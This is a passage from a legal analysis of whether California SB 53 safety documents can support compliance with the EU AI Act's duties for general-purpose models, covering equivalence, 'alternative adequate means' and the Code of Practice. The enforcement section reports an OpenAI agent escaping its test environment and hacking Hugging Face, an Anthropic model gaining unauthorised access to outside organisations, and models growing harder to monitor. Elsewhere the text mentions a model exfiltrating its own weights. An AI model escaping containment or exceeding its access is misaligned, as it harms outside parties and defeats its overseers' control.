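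Even if nothing in Chapter V forbids an equivalence decision, the Commission needs a legal basis to adopt a binding one, as it does for any binding act. A legal basis is a provision that authorises the Commission to adopt the act. This requirement follows from the principle of conferral. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act only within the competences that its member states have conferred on it in the treaties. Under Article 13, each institution must stay within the powers that the treaties give it.

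When the Commission adds to or applies a law that the Parliament and Council have passed, the legal basis has to be in that law. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for two kinds of act:

- Under Article 290, a law may let the Commission adopt delegated acts, which supplement or amend its non-essential parts. The law must explicitly define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power.
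- Under Article 291, a law that needs uniform conditions for its implementation gives the Commission, or in special cases the Council, the power to adopt implementing acts.

GDPR Article 45 and MiFIR Article 47 both give the Commission implementing powers of this second kind.

Article 97 of the AI Act lists every provision that allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts. The current list is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Four of the listed powers are in Chapter V. They cover the classification of models and the details of documentation, and none mentions foreign rules. Either the Parliament or the Council can revoke any power on the list, or block a new delegated act by objecting within three months. These controls would serve little purpose if the Commission could also adopt delegated acts outside the list. The Commission's implementing powers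 over general-purpose models also serve purposes other than recognising foreign rules.

The Commission also could not use one of its existing delegated powers to declare US rules equivalent. Article 290 reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature. The safety duties a developer must meet before selling a powerful model in Europe are almost certainly an essential element, so only the Parliament and Council could replace the EU's duties with California's.

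The Court of Justice enforces these limits. In the 2015 *Schrems* case, it found that the Commission had exceeded its power under the data-protection directive then in force, because its Safe Harbour decision also restricted what national regulators could do. That directive contained an equivalence clause. An AI equivalence decision made without one would be much easier to challenge, and if the Court struck the decision down, a developer that had relied on it to stop its European compliance work would have to start again.

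### Where the Act credits compliance with other laws

The AI Act does sometimes let compliance with another law count. The Digital Omnibus added or rewrote three such clauses in 2026.

| | Article 2(13) | Article 27(4) | Article 42(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Mainly providers of high-risk AI in regulated products | Organisations that must assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights | Providers of high-risk systems that the Cyber Resilience Act covers |
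| The other law | Listed EU product-safety laws | EU data-protection law | The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law |
| Effect | Some AI Act requirements may apply only in part or not at all | Parts of an existing assessment can go into the new one | The system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements |
| Must the Commission act first? | Yes, by 2 August 2027 | No | No |

Article 2(13) is the closest the AI Act comes to an equivalence clause. It concerns AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. If one of those laws protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as a requirement of the AI Act, that requirement can be limited, provided the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt delegated acts specifying the systems and requirements concerned, and the conditions and extent of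 the limitation.

Like GDPR Article 45, this gives the Commission a test and the power to apply it. But here the Commission compares two EU laws, which EU institutions adopted and authorities in the EU enforce. For California, it would also have to judge whether the state's attorney general will bring enough cases and whether its legislature will later weaken the statute.

Article 27(4) has a more limited effect. Some organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effects on fundamental rights, and many of them have already had to write a data-protection impact assessment. If that document meets part of the AI Act duty, they may refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the new assessment. The AI Office must design its questionnaire template to allow this where relevant. This saves drafting, but the organisation must still complete the fundamental-rights assessment.

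Article 42(3) goes the furthest because it provides for deemed compliance. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) of the European Parliament and Council text, deemed compliance applies only as far as the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act already contained this rule, and the legislature repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. No Commission decision is necessary because the legislature compared the two sets of requirements itself.

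All three clauses concern high-risk AI systems, and the other law in each is an EU law. The closest equivalent for general-purpose models is recital 118 of the original Act, which concerns models embedded in very large online platforms that must already manage systemic risks under the Digital Services Act. Under the recital, the corresponding AI Act duties should be "presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. However, a recital cannot create a legal presumption on its own, and this one also refers to an EU law.

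### Did the legislature mean to exclude foreign rules?

In several places, the Parliament and Council gave credit for compliance with other laws, but only EU laws. One could infer that they deliberately ruled out foreign equivalence for general-purpose models.

The inference has some support, because the legislature did write a test for foreign countries elsewhere in the AI Act. Article 2(4), in the Osborne Clarke consolidation, exempts foreign public authorities that use AI under agreements on law-enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided that the foreign country adequately safeguards people's fundamental rights. Article 39 also makes it possible for foreign bodies to assess high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU.

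The Digital Omnibus also supports this argument. The Parliament and Council signed it on 8 July 2026, six months after SB 53 took effect, so they had the chance to provide for American rules. Instead, they removed a Commission power from Chapter V. The original Article 56 let the Commission approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity in the EU. The Omnibus deleted that power because, according to its recitals, the Commission should have such powers only where "strictly necessary". It would be odd to read an implied power to recognise foreign law into the same chapter when the legislature had just removed the Commission's express power to approve European codes.

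Still, this is weak evidence that legislators deliberately excluded equivalence. When the EU adopted the original Act in June 2024, no US state had enacted a frontier safety law, so there was nothing comparable to exclude. The Omnibus made targeted amendments, mostly on high-risk systems and delays in preparing standards, and none of its 47 recitals discusses equivalence for foreign rules on general-purpose models.

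A simpler explanation is that the three crediting clauses mention only EU laws because the EU wrote them to reduce duplication where two of its own laws apply to the same product or the same use of AI. The AI Act also builds on EU product-safety law, under which the EU usually accepts foreign tests and certificates through international agreements and seldom through unilateral decisions about foreign rules. The drafters may have followed that practice without thinking about California.

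The legislature most likely never considered equivalence. The Commission lacks the power to declare it whether the legislators refused that power or never thought of it, because under the principle of conferral the Commission has only the powers it is given. The reason for the silence would matter only to the larger claim that the AI Office must ignore American documents altogether. That claim would require proof of a deliberate exclusion, and there is hardly any.

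### Why a US document can still serve as evidence

The principle of conferral limits only what EU institutions may do, so a developer needs no legal basis to send the AI Office its California risk assessment. The AI Office has express powers to request information and judge whether a provider complies. The phrase "alternative adequate means of compliance" in Articles 53 and 55 contains no condition about where a document comes from or which law prompted the company to write it.

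When the AI Office uses a California report to help establish which tests a developer ran, it applies Article 55 to the facts of one case. Because this involves no finding about the quality of California's law, the Office does not need the power to make such a finding.

Chapter V specifies what information a provider's technical documentation must contain, but it does not require the provider to write all of it afresh. Having already published a test result in California does not prevent a company from using it. Article 27(4), which lets organisations reuse a data-protection assessment, does not imply that reuse is unlawful wherever the Act has no such clause, because it deals with how to fill in a particular assessment that the Act requires.

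A recital in the Omnibus shows that a regulator can start from a document written for another law and remain free to disagree with it. The risk assessments and audits that very large online platforms produce under the Digital Services Act are to be the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems that form part of those platforms, while the AI Office keeps its powers to investigate and enforce. Those documents are European, so the recital does not settle how much weight an American one should get.

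A developer that submits a US report as evidence of compliance has less certainty than it would under an equivalence decision, because the AI Office can accept one report and reject the next. The EU's general principle of equal treatment gives developers some protection, since the AI Office would need a good reason to refuse proof that it had accepted from a competitor in the same situation. But the AI Office could not promise in advance to treat every California report as sufficient, because that would amount to an equivalence decision, and there is no legal basis for one.

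## Using a US report as "alternative adequate means" of compliance

Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act let a developer submit its California report to the AI Office without any new law. A provider that follows neither a code of practice nor a harmonised standard must show by other means that it meets its duties, and it may rely on documents it first wrote for California. The report then counts only as evidence, which is the weakest form of recognition. Its weight depends on what the Commission expects from such a provider and how closely it checks.

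### What the provider has to show

Under the current wording, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 53* page as of 27 July 2026, the provider must "demonstrate" its alternative means, so sending documents and waiting for questions would not be enough. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that chooses this route must argue that its means are adequate, and the Commission then assesses them.

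A provider outside the Code of Practice can use alternative means to show compliance, but it must still meet every obligation in Articles 53 and 55. An excellent safety framework doesn't make up for a missing copyright policy. The Act doesn't define "adequate", list acceptable documents, set a deadline for the Commission's answer or offer a certificate to providers that pass.

The clause still applies to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the Digital Omnibus deleted the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act. Read very literally, the clause would now require every provider to use alternative means, even those that signed the Code. In practice, the Commission takes a more sensible approach and lets providers rely on a code once it has found the code adequate.

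### What the 2025 guidelines expect

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest account of what the Commission wants. It published them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. They predate the Omnibus, and paragraph 99 still describes the since-deleted power to approve codes, but the paragraphs on alternative means do not depend on that power.

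The European Commission (2025, para. 95) expects providers that do not adhere to the Code to report their measures to the AI Office and explain how those measures ensure compliance. It suggests a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. This is only an example ("for instance"), so a provider may argue its case in another way. However, if it leaves out the comparison, the AI Office will probably make its own, and the provider will have lost the chance to explain the differences.

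In the same paragraph, the Commission warns these providers that they may get more requests for information and for access to the model throughout the model's life. It explains that it will know less about how they comply, so it will typically need more detail, including about later modifications.

A provider can also sign only part of the Code. Under paragraph 94, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of the Code for the matters in that chapter and needs alternative means of compliance for them.

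Under paragraph 96, the Commission "may" treat commitments that a provider has carried out under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Article 101 of the Act goes further and requires the Commission to take code commitments into account. A developer that has not signed the Code has no such commitments to cite, however good its California framework is.

Paragraphs 102 to 104 apply whether or not a provider has signed the Code. The AI Office promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach" and encourages informal contact while a model is still in training. It also expects providers of models with systemic risk to report proactively. A developer that has not signed would therefore be expected to explain its approach without being asked. California's timetable is of limited help here because the transparency report is not due until the model is released.

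In paragraph 103, the AI Office considers that the duty to report serious incidents covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights and a model exfiltrating its own weights. The AI Office is interpreting Article 55 itself, so this also applies outside the Code. A developer therefore could not rely on California's narrower definition, which excludes the theft of weights if nobody is injured.

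Under paragraph 104, the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented "relevant technical standards", a wider group than the EU's harmonised standards. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer whose framework names a recognised security standard should point that out.

Providers must send their documents to the Commission through a secure platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which is separate from the guidelines themselves. The page lists reports on how non-signatories intend to comply as a separate category, alongside incident reports and notifications of models with systemic risk.

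### A worked submission

Suppose a US company uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model and releases it in California and the EU on the same day in early 2027. The company's revenue is well above $500 million, and it has not signed the Code. It has a framework, a transparency report inside its system card, and unredacted versions of both.

After notifying the Commission of the model and appointing an EU representative, the company writes a covering document with an entry for each of the eight duties. In each entry, the company names the measure it relies on, cites the page of the US document that records it, and explains why the measure is enough under EU law. Where the US documents contain nothing relevant, the company attaches new material. The table's last column is a prediction based on the Act and the guidelines, and the AI Office could be stricter or more lenient.

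| EU duty | US material the company sends | What it adds | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Product facts, summaries of risk assessments | Architecture, training process and data, computing resources, energy use | Accepts the US facts as part of a larger file |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Intended uses and restrictions | A technical guide, which it also gives to those companies | Judges the guide and gives the US pages little weight |
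| Copyright policy | None | The policy, with evidence that the company respects opt-outs | Rejects a submission without it |
| Public summary of training content | None | A published summary on the official template | Rejects a submission without it |
| Model evaluation | Unredacted test records | Reasons why the methods are state of the art, records of adversarial testing | Accepts the records, questions the methods |
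| Risk assessment and mitigation | Framework, catastrophic-risk assessments | Work on other systemic risks, such as large-scale manipulation | Accepts the weapons work, rejects California's list of risks as complete |
| Serious incidents | Internal procedure for California reports | A wider definition, earlier deadlines, corrective measures | Questions any deadline copied from California |
| Cybersecurity | Framework's account of how it protects weights | Confidential evidence on the whole model and its data centres | Asks for proof that the measures work |

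Records of what the company did should be the easiest material for the AI Office to accept. If the unredacted file shows that staff ran a biological-weapons evaluation in November, and includes the questions, scores and model version, officials gain nothing by having the company restate those facts in a European format.

They would look harder at its conclusions. The transparency report might state that the model stays below the company's own danger threshold. That supports compliance with Article 55 only if the threshold is defensible, and California lets the company choose it. In the covering document, the company therefore has to justify the threshold, explain how the testers tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and say why a better test was not available. The US report may not cover any of this.

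Alongside this, the gap analysis would cover points such as outside testing, which the Code generally expects but the Act does not expressly require. If the company used only its own staff, it should say so and argue that this was adequate, perhaps because the testers did not report to the team that built the model and because outside academics could inspect the raw results. The AI Office could accept this, or it could reply that staff with shares in the company have a reason to find the model safe, and ask for an independent test.

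The AI Office should reject outright the argument that compliance with SB 53 is itself the adequate means, because accepting it would amount to an equivalence decision, which it has no power to make.

A candid gap analysis carries its own risk, because the Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent infringement. If a company lists a shortfall in its submission, has no good reason for it and leaves it open for a year, it will find it hard to argue that the infringement was neither intentional nor negligent. Hiding the shortfall would be worse, because the Commission can separately fine a provider for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request. The company should therefore fix what it can before it files and give dates for fixing the rest.

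The company also has to keep the submission current. If it changes its California framework to remove a test that the EU submission relies on, its case under Article 55 weakens as soon as it stops running the test. A company that uses one framework for both jurisdictions would benefit from checking the European consequences before editing it.

### What acceptance would be worth

Even if the AI Office is satisfied, the company will not receive a formal approval that it can show later, because the Act provides only for an "assessment" of alternative means. In practice, the company will learn the result from whether the AI Office stays silent, asks further questions or opens an investigation.

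The Commission's procedural rules offer little finality either. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, governs model evaluations and the proceedings that can lead to fines. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds no grounds for action, it must close them by a decision. It may reopen the case, for example if the decision rested on incomplete information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. If the Commission can reopen a case it has formally closed, it can also return to a report that its officials read without objecting.

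The limitation period for the Commission to impose a fine is five years from the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing, from when it stops. Each request for information restarts the five years, ordinarily up to a maximum of ten. A company that relied on a thin submission in 2027 could therefore be fined for it well into the 2030s.

EU law protects legitimate expectations, so a company with a precise and unconditional written assurance from the AI Office could argue that the Commission may not punish it for relying on that assurance. But officials have little reason to give such an assurance if they expect to learn more about the model after its release.

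The closest thing to formal acceptance is in Article 93(3). If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, to take measures against that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Part of a California framework could therefore become an EU commitment. The company might promise to run its biological-weapons evaluation before every release. It could then no longer rewrite that promise freely, as it can in California, and if it broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen any fine proceedings it had closed. The declaration would cover only the risk in question, so the company's Article 53 duties would still apply in full.

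Any assurance a company obtains applies only to that company. The assessment concerns one provider's measures for its own models, and the guidelines require a case-by-case approach. A competitor with a nearly identical California framework would have to make its own case. It probably could not copy the successful submission, because Article 53(7) places the documents under the Act's confidentiality rules. Confidentiality also makes the principle of equal treatment hard to invoke, since a company can hardly complain that the AI Office treated a rival more leniently if it can't see what the rival submitted.

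### How the AI Office can check a submission

Articles 91 to 94 and 101 of the Act give the Commission powers to check a submission. These powers get progressively more intrusive, but the Commission does not have to use all of them or follow a fixed order.

The AI Office will usually start by requesting documents or information under Article 91, though it may hold a structured dialogue before sending the request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company may answer through its lawyers but stays fully responsible for what they send.

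If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In an evaluation, the Office no longer has to rely on a written report, because its officials or the experts they appoint can run their own tests and compare the results with the company's.

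Under the implementing regulation, this access may include the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It may also require the company to switch off logging that would reveal what the testers did. If a US report describes a safeguard in general terms, testers could check directly whether the safeguard works.

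Article 93 lets the Commission request corrective measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter on EU representatives), but oddly it does not mention Article 55. To act on a weak risk assessment, the Commission would have to use another power. It could request mitigation measures if its own evaluation had raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary and appropriate, or go straight to a fine. So a US developer whose Article 55 evidence fell short might not receive a simple order to improve it, though a request for more information could have much the same effect.

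Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, the law firm's copy of the provision, shows that the Act gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on product surveillance, which requires authorities to give reasons and, except in urgent cases, to hear the company before they act. Before imposing a fine under Article 101, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The implementing regulation gives the provider at least 21 days to do so and caps its written observations at 50 pages. Annexes that serve purely as evidence do not count towards the cap, so the provider could attach its California documents as annexes if their length is proportionate. The provider would not need to translate them, because English is an official EU language. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

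If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds up on a first look at the evidence.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they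 cover cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Virkkunen did not name the companies.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. According to Mätzler, the AI Office expected providers to have drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters "another way". Providers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55.

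That description is a lawyer's paraphrase, so the requests themselves may have used different words. If it is accurate, the AI Office treats the Code's chapters as a checklist even for companies that never signed it, which would fit the gap analysis in the guidelines. It would also mean that a developer who sends a California framework without mapping it to the Code is not giving the AI Office what it asked for.

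The AI Office's next known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Virkkunen said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had first judged the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

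This is the closest thing to evidence of how the AI Office would treat a US report. The Office read what the companies had chosen to disclose, which is consistent with accepting outside documents as evidence, and then asked for more. But the account is second-hand and does not identify the documents. They may have been blog posts about the incidents, in which case we can infer little about how the Office would judge a full risk assessment.

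The incidents also show that a company could comply with California's reporting rules and still have no California report to send to the AI Office. A hack that injures nobody may fall outside California's definition of an incident, but the AI Office could well regard it as serious under paragraph 103 of the guidelines.

More detail about the Commission's questions emerged in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission had requested additional information from both companies. A Commission spokesperson said it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These may be the October questions in more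 detail rather than a second round. Either way, a transparency report published at the model's release could not have answered most of them, because they concern what the company learned and changed afterwards.

By early December, the Commission had not publicly announced formal proceedings. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected proceedings to open in December or January.

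The companies would have a serious defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that legal experts had already questioned the Act's reach on this ground in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives some support to this broad reading, because it covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. But that duty applies to providers of models on the EU market, and it is less clear how it applies to a model that a company is still testing. If the Commission takes the broad view and the Court of Justice agrees, the parts of California's documents on internal use would become much more useful in Europe.

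OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code in 2025, so signing does not prevent probing questions. A company that has not signed should expect at least as many, and the guidelines say to expect more.

The AI Office may not have enough staff to ask these questions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A gap analysis that uses a company's own definitions and tests takes longer to check than a report that follows a common structure. A short-staffed regulator might not review it for months, and the company might mistake the delay for approval.

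### Meta and xAI

Two large US developers have needed this route for different parts of their duties. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code at all, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright provisions. The Commission responded that xAI would have to show compliance with the transparency and copyright duties through alternative adequate means.

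Those positions date from the summer of 2025, and either company could sign more of the Code later. Their filings with the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta has submitted a gap analysis or, if it has, how the AI Office responded.

A California report would help Meta much more than xAI. Meta needs alternative means for every duty, including the four in Article 55, all of which the US documents partly cover. xAI can use the Code for Article 55 and needs alternative means for its remaining duties, those in Article 53. For these, the US documents provide part of the technical documentation and almost nothing else.

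Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty also applies to this route. By staying outside the Code, Meta avoids measures it considers excessive, but it faces an undefined test of adequacy instead of a published list of measures. Meta may have preferred to argue over what the Act requires rather than accept the Code's interpretation, which is a coherent choice for a company with the resources to argue.

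### Flexibility and its price

The case for alternative means is that AI changes quickly. A developer may have a better way to evaluate a model than the one the Code's drafters had in mind, and should be able to use it without waiting for a new code. The clause also prevents a voluntary code from becoming compulsory. If a measure in the Code goes beyond what Articles 53 and 55 require, a provider can decline it, explain why and, if the Commission fines it anyway, take the dispute to the Court of Justice.

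The guidelines let providers prove compliance by means other than the Code, but that freedom is more limited in practice. Once the AI Office compares every submission with the Code, a provider that chose not to sign it still has to explain each departure from it. A company that wants to avoid friction with its regulator therefore has good reason to follow the Code's structure anyway. This makes supervision more consistent, but it also gives the Code some influence over companies that never agreed to it.

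The AI Office also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. It made no such promise to providers outside the Code, although they also had informal talks with the office before enforcement began. Now that the Commission can fine both groups, the remaining differences are how many questions each can expect and how much credit the Commission gives for Code commitments when it sets a fine.

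Part of this unequal treatment is justified. A provider that explains its measures in a familiar form gives the AI Office less to investigate, and it makes sense for officials to spend their time where they know least. Different outcomes among providers outside the Code are harder to justify. Two developers could submit similar California documents, and one might face months of questions because a different official read the file or because its model was in the news. The Commission could reduce that risk, without judging California's law or disclosing trade secrets, by publishing anonymised examples of means it found adequate or inadequate.

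For now, the route suits a company with a strong safety programme and a particular objection to the Code, since it can reuse much of its American evidence and argue over the points where it disagrees. It is a poor choice for a company that mainly wants to avoid writing European documents, because making a convincing case would still mean working through the Code's measures one by one, without the benefits of signing.

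## The Code of Practice as a route for US documents

A developer that signs the Code of Practice commits to a published list of measures and may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, so it no longer has to argue about what counts as "adequate". Many of those measures result in a document, and the Code does not forbid a company from reusing text it has already written for California. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework that it presents as serving both regimes.

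### How a voluntary code gets legal effect

Article 56(1) of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, taking "international approaches" into account. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. US safety reports are relevant mainly to the third, which concerns only providers of models with systemic risk.

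Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, cite "international approaches" as one basis for the four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory must assess. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The drafters also named industry best practice among their sources, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. SB 53 was not yet law at the time, so its overlap with the Code probably comes mainly from both sets of drafters reading the same research and company policies.

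The Commission, not the experts who write a code, decides whether it is adequate. Under Article 56(6), as the European Parliament and Council reworded it in 2026, the Commission must assess whether codes cover "the obligations provided for in Articles 53 and 55". It must take "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion and publish its assessment. The Commission and the Board must also monitor whether participants achieve the code's objectives.

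The Commission assessed the current Code on 1 August 2025, before the rewording, and found that it "adequately covers" both articles, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission noted that the Code has no formal key performance indicators but accepted its reporting commitments as adequate for now. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Code's twelve commitments address, among other things, the Act's detailed documentation lists and its duty to report serious incidents.

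Signatories may rely, to a limited extent, on a code that has passed this assessment. A recital by the European Parliament and Council says codes have "limited legal effect" and do not grant a presumption of conformity. (The recital names Articles 53(4) and 54(2) as the basis for relying on codes, but the second is almost certainly an error for 55(2), since Article 54 concerns EU representatives.) The Code's statement of objectives also says that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

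Suppose a signatory follows every measure in the Code, but the AI Office still thinks its biological-weapons evaluation fell short of the state of the art. The Commission could pursue the company without having to rebut a presumption of compliance. But it would be awkward to fine a company that had followed measures the Commission itself found adequate, and the company would raise this in court. A US report included in a signatory's file can't have a stronger effect than the Code itself, so it wouldn't create a presumption of compliance either.

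In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. The page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. A signatory taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, works on applying the Code consistently. The Commission says signatories can withdraw at any time.

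### What a signatory has to write

The Safety and Security chapter requires four kinds of document, each with a rough counterpart in California.

| Code document | Main contents | When it is due | Nearest California document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Risk tiers, criteria for accepting risk, planned mitigations, forecasts, responsibilities | Final at least two weeks before launch; to the AI Office within five business days of that | Frontier AI framework |
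| Model Report | Reasons for release, test results, samples, mitigations, outside reports | By launch, then usually every six months for the most capable models | Transparency report |
| Public summaries | Short versions of the Framework and Model Report | When necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk | The published framework and transparency report |
| Incident reports | Harm, chain of events, the model's role, the company's response | First report within 2 to 15 days | Critical safety incident report |

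The Framework must define measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The company must justify why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. California requires thresholds but not this forecast.

The Model Report differs much more from its California counterpart, the transparency report. A transparency report may summarise a company's risk assessments, whereas the Code of Practice requires a Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each relevant evaluation, the company must explain how it ran and scored the test and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. It must also justify the release in detail, state when that justification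 would no longer hold, and describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office receives the Model Report unredacted, except where national security laws that bind the signatory require redactions. The clause doesn't distinguish between European and foreign laws, so an American company could probably withhold classified details of a nuclear-weapons test of its model if US law required it. The clause on the Framework has no such exception.

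A signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for going ahead with the release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. A California transparency report might supply a few paragraphs of the interim version, but it need not include the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

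The first report on an incident covers seven items, including the harm, the victims and the company's response. The company must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. California's short form could be a starting point for the first report but not for the final one.

The Code's public summaries are the easiest requirement to meet with US documents. Signatories must publish them only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken their safeguards. California already requires large developers to publish a framework and transparency reports, so a company could use the same text for both, adding the risks that California leaves out.

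### What the chapter allows a signatory to reuse

The chapter has no provision on documents written for authorities outside the EU, but several of its clauses reduce repetition, and some of these can help a company that has a California file.

The most useful clause is in Commitment 7, on Model Reports. If signatories have already given relevant information to the AI Office "in other reports and/or notifications", they may refer to those instead of repeating the information. The AI Office must have received the document, but the company could have first written it for someone else. For example, a company that sent the AI Office its unredacted California risk assessment in March, in response to a request, could cite the relevant pages in a Model Report in June. The company must still supply everything else that the Code requires.

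Test results are easier to reuse than finished reports. Under Measure 1.2, a signatory need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier risk assessments that are still appropriate. A company that tested a model's biological capabilities for its California report in October could reuse the results in Europe in December if the model had not changed. The test would have to meet the Code's standards, which include qualified staff, serious attempts to draw out the model's full abilities, and enough time. Samwald and colleagues say at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

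The Model Report must also include or link to any available reports from the independent evaluators who took part in the required tests. The same evaluator's report could therefore support both the California transparency report and the EU filing, as long as the evaluator counts as independent under the Code and its confidentiality terms allow this use.

Under the Code, signatories also "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the chapter's provisions. When they describe their security, they must explain how far it aligns with relevant international standards or other guidance. The Code's example of such guidance is a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting model weights. Signatories must also consider information from bodies such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, if the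 AI Office has endorsed them for that purpose.

A company that follows a recognised security standard in California therefore has a reason to describe that work once, in terms that also suit the AI Office. Complying with a state statute still does not count as complying with the EU AI Act.

The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If the reference model came out after the Code, the AI Office must already have its Model Report. A company that released such a model only in the United States, with only a California transparency report, therefore could not use that model as the reference for a later European launch. The company would first have to complete the Code's full risk assessment for the American model and send the AI Office a Model Report on it.

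### OpenAI's framework for two regimes

The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May 2026, is the main evidence that a single document can serve two regimes. OpenAI states in the text that the document is both its "Frontier AI Framework" under SB 53 and the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code.

OpenAI's public framework is the document that California's statute requires, but in the EU it only summarises a fuller Framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office unredacted. On 31 July, two days before the Commission could start to impose fines, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described the same public framework to European readers as an explanation of how OpenAI's practices align with the Code.

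The 20-page document covers how OpenAI identifies and assesses risks, its safeguards, incidents, security, model reports, outside experts and internal responsibilities. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second weapons tier if it can give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the third if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.

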